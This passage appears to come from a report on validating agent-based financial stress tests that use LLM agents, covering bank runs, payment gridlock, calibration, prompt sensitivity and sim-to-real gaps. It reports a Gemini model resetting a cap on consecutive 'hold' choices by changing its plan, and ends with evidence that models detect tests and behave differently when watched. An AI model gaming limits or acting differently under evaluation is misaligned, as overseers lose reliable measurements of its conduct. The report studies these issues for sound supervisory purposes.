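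The laboratory bank runs allow a rough comparison, because FRAIL's parameters also imply a minimum share of depositors who must stay. In the main version, the bank survives if at least 6.52 of 15 units, or 43 per cent, stay. Fu and colleagues also tested a weaker and a stronger bank. In the debt game, two early demands for payment are enough to cause a default. If both creditors due in round 1 demand payment, the borrower must sell so many assets that it keeps only 6.87 to meet future claims of 6.89. Seven of the eight creditors, or 88 per cent, must therefore wait until round 4.

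The table covers the four LLMs that played every version (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM and Qwen), without commitments.

| Game | Share that must stay | LLM runs that avoided failure | Groups of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bank | 76% | 0 of 20 | Most ran at 70%, all at 80% |
| Main bank | 43% | 1 of 20 | None ran at 30% or 50% |
| Stronger bank | 23% | 3 of 20 | None ran at 20% or 30% |
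| Debt rollover | 88% | 4 of 20 | All ran at 80% and 90% |

The debt game's 83 per cent failure rate is weak evidence against AI, because people would probably have failed at it too. The stronger bank's failures are more worrying, because it could survive losing three-quarters of its deposits, yet 17 of 20 groups of LLM depositors caused it to fail.

The two sets of experiments had similar incentives. In FRAIL's main version, a depositor who stays gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses at least 0.16 if it fails, so staying makes sense if survival looks at least 59 per cent likely. In the laboratory game with a 50 per cent requirement, the threshold is about 60 per cent, assuming the others either all wait or all withdraw.

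But the laboratory groups started each round with new deposits, so they could recover from a bad round, while withdrawals in FRAIL are permanent. FRAIL also gives depositors 12 chances to withdraw, and Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank runs as coordination failures*, found that people were more likely to withdraw when they had several chances instead of one. The comparison gives some reason to suspect that these four LLMs run too readily, but groups of 15 people would have to play FRAIL itself to settle the question.

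The closest human comparison for crowdfunding is a game in which missing a shared target puts everyone's money at risk. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that human groups reach the target in 50 to 60 per cent of trials. FRAIL's LLM backers succeeded in 77 per cent of runs, but they could get their pledges back.

### Fifteen copies of one model

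Every agent in a FRAIL run used the same LLM, which probably made the results more extreme. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name, for example, any city. When players were rewarded for matching, two copies of the same LLM gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When players were rewarded for differing, the copies matched 27 per cent of the time and people 4 per cent. Pairs of different LLMs matched less often than copies did.

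When many depositors use the same LLM, their similar behavior can prevent a bank run as well as cause one. In FRAIL's basic bank-run game, the bank failed every time with four of the seven LLMs and never with DeepSeek. If seven of the 15 depositors used DeepSeek and kept their money in the bank, it would survive even if the other eight withdrew. But the DeepSeek depositors had seen few withdrawals, so they might not keep their money in the bank in a mixed group. DeepSeek was also the only model that Fu and colleagues set to low reasoning effort, because at high effort it often failed to finish its answers. That setting, rather than the model itself, may explain why its bank never failed.

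Anand and colleagues found that LLM investors were less prone to runs on a fund than Q-learning investors, but the LLM investors' behaviour was more varied and harder to predict.

### An AI cash manager that holds back

Banks face a similar problem when they pay one another. Each can use less of its own cash by waiting for the others' payments, as in the Bank of Canada's reinforcement learning experiment, but if every bank waits, no payments are made.

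In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model to manage a bank's cash in three short scenarios. They ran each scenario ten times.

In one scenario, the bank holds $10 and has two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model delayed both small payments every time. It did the same in all ten trials when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5 per cent, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1 per cent.

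Aldasoro and Desai call holding back the two payments prudent, but it looks excessive when an urgent payment is so unlikely. Sending them would leave $8, too little for the $10 urgent payment. If the chance of that payment is 1 per cent, sending them delays an expected $0.10 of urgent payments (0.01 × $10), while holding back delays $2 for certain. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar costs at least 20 times as much as delaying an ordinary one, or 200 times as much if the chance is 0.1 per cent. The prompt gave no delay costs, so the model had no basis for assuming either ratio.

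In another scenario, the bank had payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 immediately and a 50 per cent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment later. The model sent only the $1 payment in nine of ten trials. Sending the $2 payment instead would have been better, because the bank could still have covered the urgent payment if the $2 arrived, and would have fallen short whichever payment it sent if the $2 didn't arrive.

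The model also had to decide how much money to obtain before the day began, given a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5 in each of the next two periods. It chose $5 in eight of ten trials and more in the others. Choosing $5 was sensible because that amount plus the expected receipts would cover everything the bank might have to pay.

Caution like this helps a single bank. If another bank's systems fail and its payments stop, a bank with spare cash can still make its urgent payments without emergency borrowing. The trouble comes when every bank does the same. Suppose two banks have $10 each, owe each other two $1 payments and worry about an urgent $10 payment:

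- If both send, each gets its $2 back and still has $10.
- If only one sends, it has $8 left and cannot cover an urgent payment.
- If both hold back, each keeps its $10, but all four payments are late for no benefit.

Either bank can guarantee that it keeps $10 only by holding back, so an o3 agent at each bank would probably do that. Payments could then stop even though the banks together had plenty of money. The model's third choice would also become dangerous, because the 99 per cent chance of receiving $5 depends on other banks sending it. Records from before banks adopted such agents could badly overstate that chance.

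Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that their agent considered only its own bank's costs, and they suggest putting several agents in a simulated payment system. Until someone runs such a simulation, gridlock among AI cash managers remains an inference from one agent's answers. The simulation could also test a remedy similar to FRAIL's early commitments, such as a rule requiring every bank to send a set share of its payments by midday.

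## How to validate a model that contains AI agents

Suppose a central bank ran that simulation and the AI cash managers in it stopped paying one another. The gridlock might be a real danger, or it might come from a bug, an odd prompt or an unlucky run. Validation means checking whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, with evidence not used to build it.

### Code, decisions, system and forecasts

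The easiest check is whether the program does what its designers intended. A modeller can run it on a case small enough to work out by hand, such as the two-bank fire sale, where each bank's first sale should be 19 units. The accounts should also follow a rule that economists call stock-flow consistency: every loan is one agent's asset and another's debt, and every payment leaves one account and enters another. A model without this rule can create money by accident, which would invalidate a simulation of a cash shortage. In *Three Essays in Agent-Based Macroeconomics*, Fierro surveyed 29 papers on economy-wide agent-based models and found that slightly more than half imposed the rule.

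Researchers need to check the agents' decisions separately, comparing stand-ins with people and replicas with the product they copy. For stand-ins, they can use results from laboratory experiments on bank runs and bubbles, or compare the agents with theory, as Li and colleagues did for changes of trading style. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers first reproduce established experimental results and then predict new ones. The new predictions are better evidence because the established results may be in the LLM's training data.

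Realistic agents can still produce an unrealistic market. Itkin's surrogate copied LLM traders well but did not reproduce the market's large price jumps. Modellers therefore also have to compare simulated prices, volumes and failures with real ones. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers tend to treat a convincing agent as evidence for the whole simulation. It cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on LLM social simulations relied mainly on believability, meaning that people or other LLMs judged the behaviour plausible.

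The hardest check is to forecast data that the modeller has not used. CANVAS, the Bank of Canada's model, forecast GDP well and inflation less well. Borsos and colleagues also report that a euro-area model by Hommes and Poledna (2023) generally forecast better than conventional models during the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the European debt crisis and the Covid recession. This is better evidence than most agent-based models have. But the modellers designed it after all three crises, and a GDP forecast does not test whether a model can predict which funds will sell.

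### Fitting the parameters

Every agent-based model has parameters that nobody can observe directly, such as how strongly traders react to a loss. Calibration means choosing them so that the model's output matches chosen data. The usual method matches moments, which are summary statistics such as the volatility of daily prices. The modeller looks for the parameters θ that make this distance as small as possible:

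*J*(θ) = (*g* − *ĝ*(θ))′ *W* (*g* − *ĝ*(θ))

Here *g* is the list of moments in the real data, *ĝ*(θ) is the same list averaged over one or more simulations, *W* is a matrix of weights and the prime mark means "transpose". In the simplest case, the formula squares each gap between a real moment and its simulated value, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a real market has a daily volatility of 1.0 per cent and a correlation of 0.20 between the size of one day's price change and the next. The model produces 1.2 and 0.20 with one set of parameters, and 1.0 and 0.15 with another. If both weights are 1, the distances are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.05² = 0.0025, so the second set fits better. But modellers often give more weight to moments they can estimate precisely. If the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.02, the weights are 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/0.02² = 2,500. The distances become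 1 and 6.25, so the first set fits better.

*Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine* (2021) uses this method for its speed and simplicity but lists the common criticisms that the choice of moments is arbitrary, that the search for the smallest distance can get stuck at a poor solution, and that the method produces a single answer without indicating its uncertainty.

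Newer methods, called simulation-based inference, estimate how probable each set of parameters is. In the simplest version, a program draws parameters at random from a plausible range, runs the model, and keeps the draws whose output resembles the real data. If the kept draws are all close together, the data narrow the parameters to a small range. If they are far apart, the modeller should run the stress test with many of them. Platt (2019) found in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* that Bayesian estimation, which includes this approach, consistently gave better estimates than minimising a distance, though no method could yet calibrate large models definitively.

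The main obstacle is computing time. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) note in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* that many methods for fitting these models to data need hundreds of thousands of simulations. That is affordable when agents follow handwritten rules, but even with the cheaper LLMs, 100,000 simulations of 10,000 agents would cost at least $2.5 million.

Dyer and colleagues instead train a neural network on pairs of parameters and simulated data, so that it can take in data and output a probability for each possible set of parameters. They found that this gave more accurate estimates from far fewer simulations. The trained network can also be used on new data without new simulations, although *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) warns that it can transfer poorly. For example, a network trained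 on simulations of calm markets could give wrong estimates for data from a crash.

An LLM agent has no parameter for fear, but the modeller can change its prompt, personality, memory or underlying LLM, with no natural limit to the combinations. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) argues that, as a result, when a simulation fits the data badly, the modeller cannot tell whether better settings would fix it or whether the design itself is wrong. The paper proposes measuring how well each design can do across all the settings the modeller is willing to allow before comparing designs. Once a modeller uses a past crisis to improve the prompt, that crisis can no longer serve as independent evidence.

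### Why realistic-looking prices are weak evidence

Many papers on simulated markets support their models with stylised facts, statistical patterns that appear in most real markets. Two of the best known are fat-tailed returns, where extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve implies, and volatility clustering, where large moves tend to follow large moves.

Very different models can reproduce the same stylised facts. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, studied a model of fast and slow traders that reproduced them, but they could not calibrate it reliably to real trades in a share on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) explains that when several sets of parameters produce the same stylised facts, a modeller cannot be sure which parameter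 caused a change in the results.

A small example shows how badly this can mislead a supervisor. Suppose each day's return is

*r*ₜ = *b* × *r*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is the effect of news, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and *b* is the effect of traders reacting to yesterday's price change. In one market, the traders follow trends and buy after a rise, so *b* is 0.5. In the other, they sell after a rise and buy after a fall, so *b* is −0.5. The standard deviation of returns is 1/√(1 − *b*²) per cent, which is the same in both markets because *b* is squared. If good and bad news of any given size are equally likely, the markets also have the same fat tails and the same volatility clustering.

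Now a public fund tries to calm the market by buying after falls and selling after rises, which lowers *b* by 0.3.

| Traders' rule | Volatility before | *b* with the fund | Volatility with the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the trend (*b* = 0.5) | 1.15% | 0.2 | 1.02% |
| Trade against it (*b* = −0.5) | 1.15% | −0.8 | 1.67% |

The policy works in the first market, but in the second, where prices already bounced back too far after each move, the fund makes them bounce back further. A modeller who had matched only the stylised facts would have had no reason to choose one rule over the other.

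The correlation between one day's return and the next would distinguish these two markets, so a careful modeller would match that too. Matching more moments rules out more models, but those moments still describe how the market behaved under the old policy. A more informative test is to change something in the model and check whether it responds as real markets have responded to similar changes.

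Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, tested responses in this way. They used the TwinMarket simulator to simulate markets for five Chinese industry indices, each with ten LLM agents. Every morning, the agents saw a public reference level for the index. The levels followed the index's real path in some runs and its mirror image in others, with every gain turned into an equal loss. A simulation that could only replay history would have failed on the mirror image. On a scale from 0 to 1, these markets scored 0.92 for tracking the real path and 0.88 for the reversed one.

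The test also exposed a weakness that a comparison with history could have hidden. The average tracking score was 0.89 with three traders who followed price patterns for every seven who studied company accounts, but only 0.36 when all the traders followed price patterns. However, the reference level was the value the index was meant to reach that day, so a high score partly means that the agents followed a number in the prompt. A supervisor would learn more by changing a margin requirement or a deposit guarantee.

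### Wording and chance

AI agents add some problems that handwritten rules do not have, starting with their sensitivity to wording.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The researchers described the same strategic personality in either a paragraph or a bulleted list, and ran each version 30 times.

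| LLM | Gap in cooperation between formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 |

A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting was harmless. The effects were also hard to predict. Describing the game in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative, but changing how the prompt presented earlier moves made little difference. Depositors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a bank face a similar choice, so the results of a simulated bank run could also depend on formatting details such as whether the prompt uses bullet points.

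The best remedy is to run several prompt wordings on several LLMs and report whether the conclusion holds. Ye and colleagues separate changes that ought to matter from those that should not. A denser network of depositors may well produce a faster run, so a change in the result shows where the conclusion applies. If the result changes because the balance sheet is now in a table, the change reflects the software more than it reflects banks. When an agent replicates a real product, the modeller should use that product's own prompt, because the prompt is part of the product. Trying other wordings then shows how differently two products with the same LLM might behave.

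LLM simulations can also give different results with the same set-up. Saxena and colleagues ran one market 50 times with the same six LLMs, changing only the random seed. A bubble formed in 52 per cent of runs, the price stayed calm in 30 per cent, and it was volatile without a bubble in the rest. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 quiet rounds. If half of all runs produce a bubble, three runs will all have a bubble or all lack one a quarter of the time, so a study with three runs could easily mistake chance for a consistent result.

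Repeating the simulation deals with variation between runs, provided the researchers report the whole spread of outcomes. Making a single run reproducible is harder. Saxena and colleagues could fix the seeds of open models on their own computers, but OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" results, and Google's service did not allow reproducible runs. Researchers who use such services can save every prompt and reply, which at least lets others trace how a simulated crash happened.

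### Crises the model has read about

Replaying a past crisis, a natural test for a stress-testing model, works poorly when the agents use an LLM that was trained on accounts of how the crisis ended. If a prompt tells a simulated depositor that it is March 2023 and the bank is Silicon Valley Bank, the depositor may withdraw because the LLM was trained on reports of the bank's failure.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the usual precautions with multiple-choice questions about American inflation, interest rates and share prices between 1999 and 2026. They excluded questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure, so guessing would succeed about 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5 answered 76 per cent correctly but said it knew the answer only 38 per cent of the time. When it said it did not know, it was still right 61 per cent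 of the time. Validators therefore cannot rely on asking a model what it remembers.

Prompting the model to disregard later events does not stop it from using them either. When prompted to answer as if the date were before the event, GPT-5 described only 1 per cent of its answers as already known, down from 39 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed, which means it was presenting remembered facts as predictions.

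The effect on financial results can be large. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which the risk-adjusted returns of LLM trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent after the period covered by the models' training data. Different market conditions may explain part of the fall.

Testing on events after the developer's stated cutoff is safer. Most known errors in stated cutoffs are on the safe side, because the model's knowledge ends earlier than stated. The same survey reports a gap of three to six months for the 2026 models, and Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had little knowledge of events after mid-2021, despite a stated cutoff of December 2023. But a recent model leaves only a few months of data to test on, which will probably not include a crisis.

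Researchers have tried several ways to make older data usable:

- *Agentic Trading* describes tests that hide the names of assets and the dates. This helps with ordinary trading days, but an LLM could recognise the 2022 gilt crisis from pension funds selling government bonds in a hurry.
- Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, reduce the influence of remembered outcomes while the model is writing its answer. In tests on five large companies' shares, this cut one model's average simulated return on past data by 67 per cent. For the three larger models, it barely changed results for 2025, as one would hope. The five models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.
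- Some developers train models only on text from before a chosen date. Those that Qian and colleagues tested were small, and answered at close to the rate of guessing even about the period their training covered, so they may be too weak to play a bank's risk manager.

The best way to keep hindsight out of a stress test is to invent the crisis, with fictional banks and a new combination of shocks. The modeller can also give a failed bank's name to a sound balance sheet and see whether depositors run because of the name. An invented crisis has no true outcome to compare with, so it can show how the agents behave without hindsight but not whether that behaviour is right.

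### Stated reasons and new versions

A possible advantage of LLM agents over neural networks trained by reinforcement learning is that they usually explain their decisions. A supervisor could read that a simulated fund sold because it feared withdrawals, but that explanation might be wrong. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 was often wrong about its own knowledge. This does not prove that it is also wrong about its reasons, since knowing a fact is different from having a reason, but it is a good argument for checking the explanations.

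A modeller can test an agent's explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the fund's explanation is that it sold because of withdrawals, the modeller can remove the withdrawals from the prompt, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the fund still sells, its explanation was incomplete at best. Saxena and colleagues followed this approach. Their agents' written explanations suggested that bubbles came from traders who expected price rises to accelerate. The researchers then encouraged that kind of forecasting in the prompt and found that it affected whether bubbles formed.

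Developers also update and withdraw their models, and a small change in version can matter, as it did for Claude Sonnet in Hansen and Lee's trading game, so a validation of one version is weak evidence about the next. A central bank can avoid this problem for stand-ins by keeping a copy of an open model on its own computers. A replica has to change when the product does, but the modeller can test each new version on a fixed set of situations and repeat the full validation if the answers shift.

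### How many runs a rare event needs

A small number of runs will usually miss a rare event. If a banking collapse occurs in 1 per cent of simulations, 30 runs have a 74 per cent chance of containing none (0.99³⁰), and even 100 runs have a 37 per cent chance.

To estimate a probability *p* to within *d* either way, with 95 per cent confidence, a modeller needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

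runs. For a 1 per cent event and a margin of half a percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,500. The table adds the cost for a simulation of 10,000 agents, at $25 to $70 per run for cheaper LLMs and $400 to $600 for more expensive ones.

| Estimate | Runs | Cheaper LLMs | More expensive LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ± 0.5 points | 1,500 | $38,000–$105,000 | $600,000–$900,000 |
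| 1% ± 0.2 points | 9,500 | $240,000–$670,000 | $3.8–5.7 million |
| 1% ± 0.1 points | 38,000 | $950,000–$2.7 million | $15–23 million |

Comparing policies takes more runs. A modeller needs about 4,700 runs with a new rule and 4,700 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rule halves the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. All these runs are for one scenario, one prompt wording and one LLM.

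Splitting the event into stages reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose one simulation in ten reaches severe stress, and one in ten of those ends in collapse. The modeller can save the stressed states and restart the simulation from them many times. Estimating the two 10 per cent probabilities separately takes about 550 runs instead of 1,500, as long as the saved states are varied. The restarted runs are also shorter. Surrogate models can reduce the computation further.

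Simulating fewer agents may also be a good way to save money. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) reports that adding LLM agents raised costs roughly in proportion but did not consistently make the simulated market track the real one better. In its design, the LLM interprets the news once for each type of investor, so adding more investors of the same type requires no further interpretation. This design suits a study of customers who share one assistant better than a study of stand-ins, which need variety.

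More runs reduce only the error from chance. If the agents' selling rule is wrong, 38,000 runs will give a precise but inaccurate estimate.

### What such a model is for

Critics of agent-based models say that no validation technique can make up for the shortage of crises. A weather forecaster can check thousands of forecasts, but a country may have two or three banking crises in a lifetime, each under different rules. Even a model that is right only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. The argument is stronger for AI agents, because nobody has data on a banking crisis in which AI systems made most of the decisions. Ye and colleagues discuss a related view, that LLM simulations should be used only to suggest hypotheses because LLMs are not people.

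Defenders reply that these models should not be judged by how well they forecast. Fierro distinguishes models built to estimate how much a policy would change the economy from "toy" models, which help people understand how something could happen. A toy model must get cause and effect right, but it does not need to match the size of real events. On this view, a stress test with AI agents could rank the mechanisms that spread losses and find weak points without predicting when a crisis will come.

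The defence is convincing when a simulation finds a weak point, because the simulation only has to indicate where to look and the evidence can come from elsewhere. If simulated funds all try to borrow from the same three banks, for example, a supervisor can read the loan agreements and ask the banks whether they would lend. But a simulation that finds no weak point does not show that there are none, since it may lack the action that would have caused one.

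Ranking mechanisms, for example by saying that selling rules matter more than the number of AI providers, is a claim about cause and effect. The public fund in the two-market example shows that a wrong decision rule can reverse such a claim. Kohli's best remedy for forced selling also changed with the rule the assistants followed. A ranking is trustworthy only if it holds under every decision rule that the evidence allows. Ye and colleagues likewise ask for stronger checks as claims move from suggesting a possibility to explaining a mechanism to recommending a policy.

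Because crises are rare, Fierro suggests testing one link in the chain at a time. For example, researchers could test the ECB model's link between fund sales and bank losses on ordinary months in which some funds had heavy withdrawals. None of the 29 papers in Fierro's survey tested its conclusions on real data independently of the model. Another approach is to estimate the pattern of causes in both simulated and real data and compare the two. Fierro reports that one well-known model of the whole economy matched 65 to 85 per cent of the estimated real pattern.

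### What a credible study should report

A supervisor reading a study of this kind should be able to find:

- the decision the results are meant to inform, and whether each AI agent is a stand-in or a replica
- hand-worked cases that the code reproduces, and how it treats unreadable replies
- the data used for calibration, and separate data used for validation
- agents' choices next to those of real people or of the deployed product
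- the exact LLM version, settings and prompts, with saved replies
- results for several wordings and more than one LLM, including those that weaken the conclusion
- the number of runs, with a margin of error for every probability
- the end of the LLM's training data, and results with names and dates changed
- the model's response to a policy or shock whose real effect is known
- the same simulation with simple rule-based agents

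The last item, a comparison with a formula-based rule, is the easiest to leave out and often the most revealing. Without the formula-based runs in Rajan and Ruaño's study, readers might have credited the LLM with results that came from the network and the banks' finances. The rule should have the same information as the LLM and an equal chance to fit the data, or the comparison will be biased toward the LLM.

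It also matters which rule-based model the LLM is compared with. Saxena and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's bubbles with a textbook model in which traders forecast perfectly. When they tuned the textbook model to overprice the asset by about as much as people did, its price stayed constant for most of the experiment, while people's prices and Qwen's kept moving. Qwen clearly imitated people better. But Saxena and colleagues say that existing simple models, in which traders switch to whichever forecasting rule has worked best recently, describe people's bubbles better than perfect forecasting does. An LLM stand-in would have to beat one of those models to justify its cost.

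## Whether simulated AI behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

A supervisor who simulates AI traders wants to know what AI systems at real banks and funds would do in a crisis. Getting from the simulation to the crisis takes an argument with five premises:

1. The simulated agent is the deployed one, with the same model, scaffold, limits and human approvals.
2. It sees the kind of information it would see in a real crisis.
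3. It treats a simulated situation as it treats a real one.
4. It stays the same between the test and the crisis.
5. The simulated mix of agents matches the market's.

If all five assumptions held, the market would react to a shock much as the simulation did. In practice each will be partly wrong, so the supervisor needs to know how large an error each could cause. This argument applies only to replicas of deployed AI systems, since an AI standing in for human decision-makers would have to match their behaviour instead.

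### The same traders on paper and with real money

The most direct evidence comes from running the same trading methods in simulated and real markets on the same dates. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested 32 AI methods in up to three stages. A backtest replayed past prices, paper trading sent simulated orders to an exchange at current prices, and live trading used real money. Four methods reached the live stage, which ran from 24 August to 21 September 2026. Three were machine-learning models that forecast prices (LSTM, TRA and XGBoost), and one was the LLM Qwen. The table shows each method's results for those four weeks.

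| Method | Return: backtest | Return: paper | Return: real money | Largest fall: backtest | Largest fall: paper | Largest fall: real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% | 18.4% | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

On average, paper trading missed the real return by 2.9 percentage points and the backtest by 3.2. Yu and colleagues conclude that paper trading is the better guide, mainly because its error on two risk-adjusted measures of return was half the backtest's. For Qwen, however, the backtest came closer to the real result on every measure except the largest fall, where the two tied.

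Four weeks of trading by one LLM cannot settle which is better. Wang (2026) found in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that two runs of the same model in the same market, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Those runs traded American shares for most of a year, so the figure does not carry over directly, but Qwen's 6.4-point gap between paper and real-money trading could be partly chance.

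The backtest did rank the four methods correctly, both by return and by largest fall. A change of period weakened backtest predictions far more than the change from simulated to real money. Fourteen methods, eight machine-learning models and six others, went from a backtest on 2025 data to paper trading between June and September 2026. All eight machine-learning models made money in the backtest, but only two did in paper trading. The six other methods, five of them based on LLMs, all lost money in the backtest and made money in paper trading.

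Some LLMs also took very different amounts of risk in the two periods, although Bitcoin's volatility was about 42 per cent a year in both. The volatility of Qwen's portfolio fell from 189 to 39 per cent, and DeepSeek's fell from 261 to 25 per cent. A supervisor who relied on the 2025 data would have greatly overestimated the risk DeepSeek took a few months later, even though the researchers had kept its settings fixed.

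### Limits and approvals

A simulated replica of a deployed agent needs the same model and the same scaffold. In the live trials of *When Agents Trade* (2025), one trading agent lost 38.7 per cent on Tesla shares when running on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9 per cent when running on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The scaffold can matter just as much. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of LLM agents run in 2026 by DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds AI traders. In the first, Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrencies with customers' real money for 21 days. The second, DXAP, mostly used paper accounts. Customers of both could set five sliders, including one for trading frequency, and could also write instructions. When the two conflicted, the sliders generally prevailed in Terminal Pro, while in DXAP the written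 instructions routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider. A modeller who knew only the LLM and the customers' settings would have had to guess whether the sliders or the instructions would prevail.

Safeguards may also fail to run as designed. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents run by their own company, Hygentra. About 18 per cent of the trades involved real orders. The agents kept 97.5 per cent of their losses within the limits they had declared, but between 13 and 25 August a configuration setting switched off the automatic stop-losses. A software error in DXAP left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders during a two-day period. A simulation built from either system's design documents would have included every stop-loss.

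A simulation of the AI alone would not show how human review affects trading. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), financial firms generally keep a human in the loop when AI trades real money. This could slow a fire sale or hold up a sensible trade. If an approver spends two minutes on each order and 90 orders arrive together, the last one waits three hours for a decision. The approver might also reject some of the orders.

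A modeller cannot always run an agent without a limit and apply the limit to the results afterwards, because the agent may change its behaviour in response to the limit. The startup Nof1, which runs an LLM trading contest called Alpha Arena, describes an example in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not choose "hold" more than three times in a row. The model issued a command to change its trading plan, which reset the count, and then went back to holding.

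This is still the easiest condition to meet, because a firm can supply its actual software, settings and approval process, and can check its records to see whether the safeguards were switched on.

### What the agent sees in a crisis

A small change in what agents see can start a sell-off. In Terminal Pro, the organisers periodically eliminated the smallest cryptocurrency and compensated its holders. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), the team's account of the system, includes a test in which the price of one such coin, DOGPANTS, crashed. The agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although they could have made more money by holding the coin for the compensation. Their prompt had mentioned the crash first, and when the team rewrote it to mention the compensation first, the share of available money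 that agents invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent in one test group.

Simulated depositors could make the same mistake if their prompt opened with the bank's falling share price and mentioned deposit insurance only at the end. To predict what a banking assistant would do, the modeller has to know what information that product gives its model, and in what order.

Simulation results also depend on when information becomes available. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and sold them short after bad ones. The rule appeared to earn 0.32 per cent per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but many headlines had come out after the market closed. When the backtest used each headline only after its publication, the rule lost 0.07 per cent per trade. A crisis simulation with the same flaw would show funds selling before they could have known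 the news.

Live benchmarks such as *LiveTradeBench* (2025) avoid this problem because they test models on news as it happens, so the news cannot have leaked beforehand. But Wang points out that each trading day happens only once, so researchers cannot run a new model on the same days.

The agent also sees the results of its own orders, and simulators tend to make these look better than they would be in a real market. In the trials by Yu and colleagues, the gap between the price a method intended to trade at and the price it got was about six times as large with real money as in paper trading. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) reports that the ranking of twelve trading strategies by risk-adjusted return depended on how the simulator filled their orders, even though all twelve faced identical price paths.

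One such assumption directly affects fire sales. In the DXAP paper-trading accounts, losing positions were forced to close roughly twice as late as they would have been on the real exchange. A stress test with that flaw would delay the forced selling and could miss the sales that push other traders over their limits.

None of these trials covered the collapse of a large bank or a freeze in lending. In such a crisis, price feeds may stop and lenders may not respond, so agents would see missing and contradictory data that is rare in the available records.

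### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, cited evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real life. A supervisor running a stress test may therefore be measuring how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

AI models in safety tests now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI likewise finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety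 tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data can reveal a test, and a simulated market contains plenty of it, such as records of a bank that no newspaper has mentioned.

The 96 per cent figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the model's answers were misleading. The error in a stress test depends on two differences:

error = (*s* − *d*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *s* is the share of simulated decisions in which the model suspects a test, and *d* is the share of real decisions in which it does. *p*₁ is its probability of selling when it suspects a test, and *p*₀ is the probability when it doesn't. The formula assumes that suspicion has the same effect in both settings.

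Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of simulated decisions and 10 per cent of real ones, and that it sells 20 per cent of the time when suspicious and 50 per cent otherwise. It would sell in about 21 per cent of simulated decisions but 47 per cent of real ones. The two rates would match if the model were just as suspicious in real use, or if suspicion did not affect its trading. A supervisor therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and how suspicion changes its trading, and cannot infer either from a high rate of suspicion in safety tests.

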